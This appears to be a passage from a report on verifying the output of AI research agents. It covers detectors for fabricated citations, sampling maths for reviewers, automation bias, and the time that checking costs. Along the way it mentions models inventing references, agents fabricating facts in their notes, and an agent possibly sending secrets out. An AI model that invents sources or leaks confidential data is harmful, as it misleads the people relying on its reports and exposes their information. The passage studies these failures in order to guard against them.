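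CiteAudit's 5 per cent false-alarm rate would still cause a lot of work. If 390 of every 100,000 references are invented, the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, CiteAudit would catch about 370 but also flag about 5,100 genuine ones. Only one flag in 15 would be right. Some other flags would point to real papers cited with wrong details, because CiteAudit counts those references as fake too. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) introduces a test that identifies which detail is wrong. It includes references from 647 papers that the ICLR 2026 conference rejected without review because of fabricated references.

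*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes a classifier that checks references without sending anything to outside services. It relies only on 27 features of a reference's text, such as the number of authors, the year and the length of the journal's name. Naser trained it on 69,557 references that ten models had produced without searching. References presumed to be invented had fewer authors on average, and only 5 per cent of them contained "et al.", compared with 22 per cent of verified ones.

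The classifier was right on 79.1 per cent of references, compared with 58 per cent for calling every reference real. Given one invented and one real reference, it ranked the invented one as more suspicious 87.6 per cent of the time. This figure, known as the AUC, averaged 83.4 per cent for models not included in the classifier's training, with a range of 67.2 to 91.6 per cent.

The classifier's labels are a serious weakness. Naser estimates that 58.3 per cent of the references labelled as hallucinated were probably real papers that narrowly missed his threshold for a match. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise carelessly written references. It could help decide which references to check first, but its classification alone is weak evidence that a reference was invented.

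Naser also found that 95.6 per cent of titles suggested by at least three models matched a real work, compared with 16.5 per cent of those suggested by only one. But comparing models' suggestions on a confidential topic may disclose the question to several AI providers.

### What a random check can show

A person who cannot check everything can check a random sample. If 5 per cent of claims are wrong and the reviewer recognises every error, the chance of finding at least one among 20 claims is

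1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

With 60 claims, the chance of catching at least one error is about 95 per cent. But if reviewers recognise only 60 per cent of errors, the chance falls to 46 per cent for 20 claims and 84 per cent for 60.

Correcting the errors found in a sample does not fix the rest of the report. If 5 per cent of a report's 300 claims are wrong, it contains 15 errors. A reviewer who checks a sample of 20 claims will find one of them on average, and one who checks 60 will find three, leaving 12 in the text. The sample indicates how far to trust the whole report, so when an error turns up it is sensible to look for its cause, check everything that depends on it and perhaps run the research again. Even if a perfect reviewer finds no errors in 60 claims, the true error rate could still be close to 5 per cent.

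### When to check

To prevent leaks, a person has to act before the agent has both a secret and a way to send it out. Choosing which folders to connect takes little time and can remove the risk. The question about the bike's price requires the cost sheet but not the acquisition notes, so the product manager could leave the notes out.

Checking the agent's notes is a good first step toward accuracy. Zhan and colleagues traced more wrong answers to fabrication in these summaries than to any other cause. If six claims in the report would rest on one wrong sales figure, correcting it in the notes before the agent writes fixes all six. A good time to check them is after the last search, since false documents that arrived just before writing misled agents most often. The finished text still needs a check because the model can add errors as it writes. A reviewer with limited time should start with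 the claims that would change the decision, rather than a random sample.

### Reviewers who trust too much

Human review works only if people do it. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7 per cent of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80 per cent had never suspected a fake one. Among 94 authors, 41.5 per cent copied reference entries without checking them. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval can make matters worse because people tire of them.

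People also tend to rely too much on automated advice, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though the strength of the bias varies with the task and with who is accountable. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), people who tried an AI tool for literature reviews rated their trust in its unchecked output at 3.02 out of 5 on average. This measure of their attitude does not show that they would skip checking the output.

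Distrust can also reduce checking. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) found that reviewers worked harder to verify citations they considered more trustworthy. It warns that reviewers may stop checking as invented references spread. Even so, fewer than 10 per cent of them wanted to leave the checking entirely to AI.

The design of the review can help. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also helps. The experts in *DeepFact* worked in this order, and those who first judged a claim correctly rarely changed their minds after seeing a wrong verdict. The order may be the reason, but there was no comparison group. A review tool could therefore show each claim beside the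 passage it cites, ask for a judgement, and only then show the automatic checker's verdict.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

One objection is that all this checking removes the reason for using an agent. If the product manager checks all 300 claims at three minutes each, she spends 15 hours on checking alone, when she could have written the report herself in 16.

The usual reply is that she need not check everything herself, because AI can prepare the evidence for her. In the first audit round of *DeepFact*, experts spent about 45 per cent less time per claim than when they had judged the claims unaided, and they were more accurate. They saved some of that time because they already knew the reports. The study also didn't compare this checking with doing the research by hand, so it doesn't show a net saving. *Usable Is Not Enough* asked people how much time they expected to save,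 but nobody in that study completed a full review.

The answer therefore depends on how many claims matter and how hard they are to check. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 expert hours to check 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each, including the repeated rounds. If the bike company's decision depends on 20 claims, checking them takes one hour at three minutes each, but more than eight hours at 25 minutes each, which is about half the time the agent was supposed to save.
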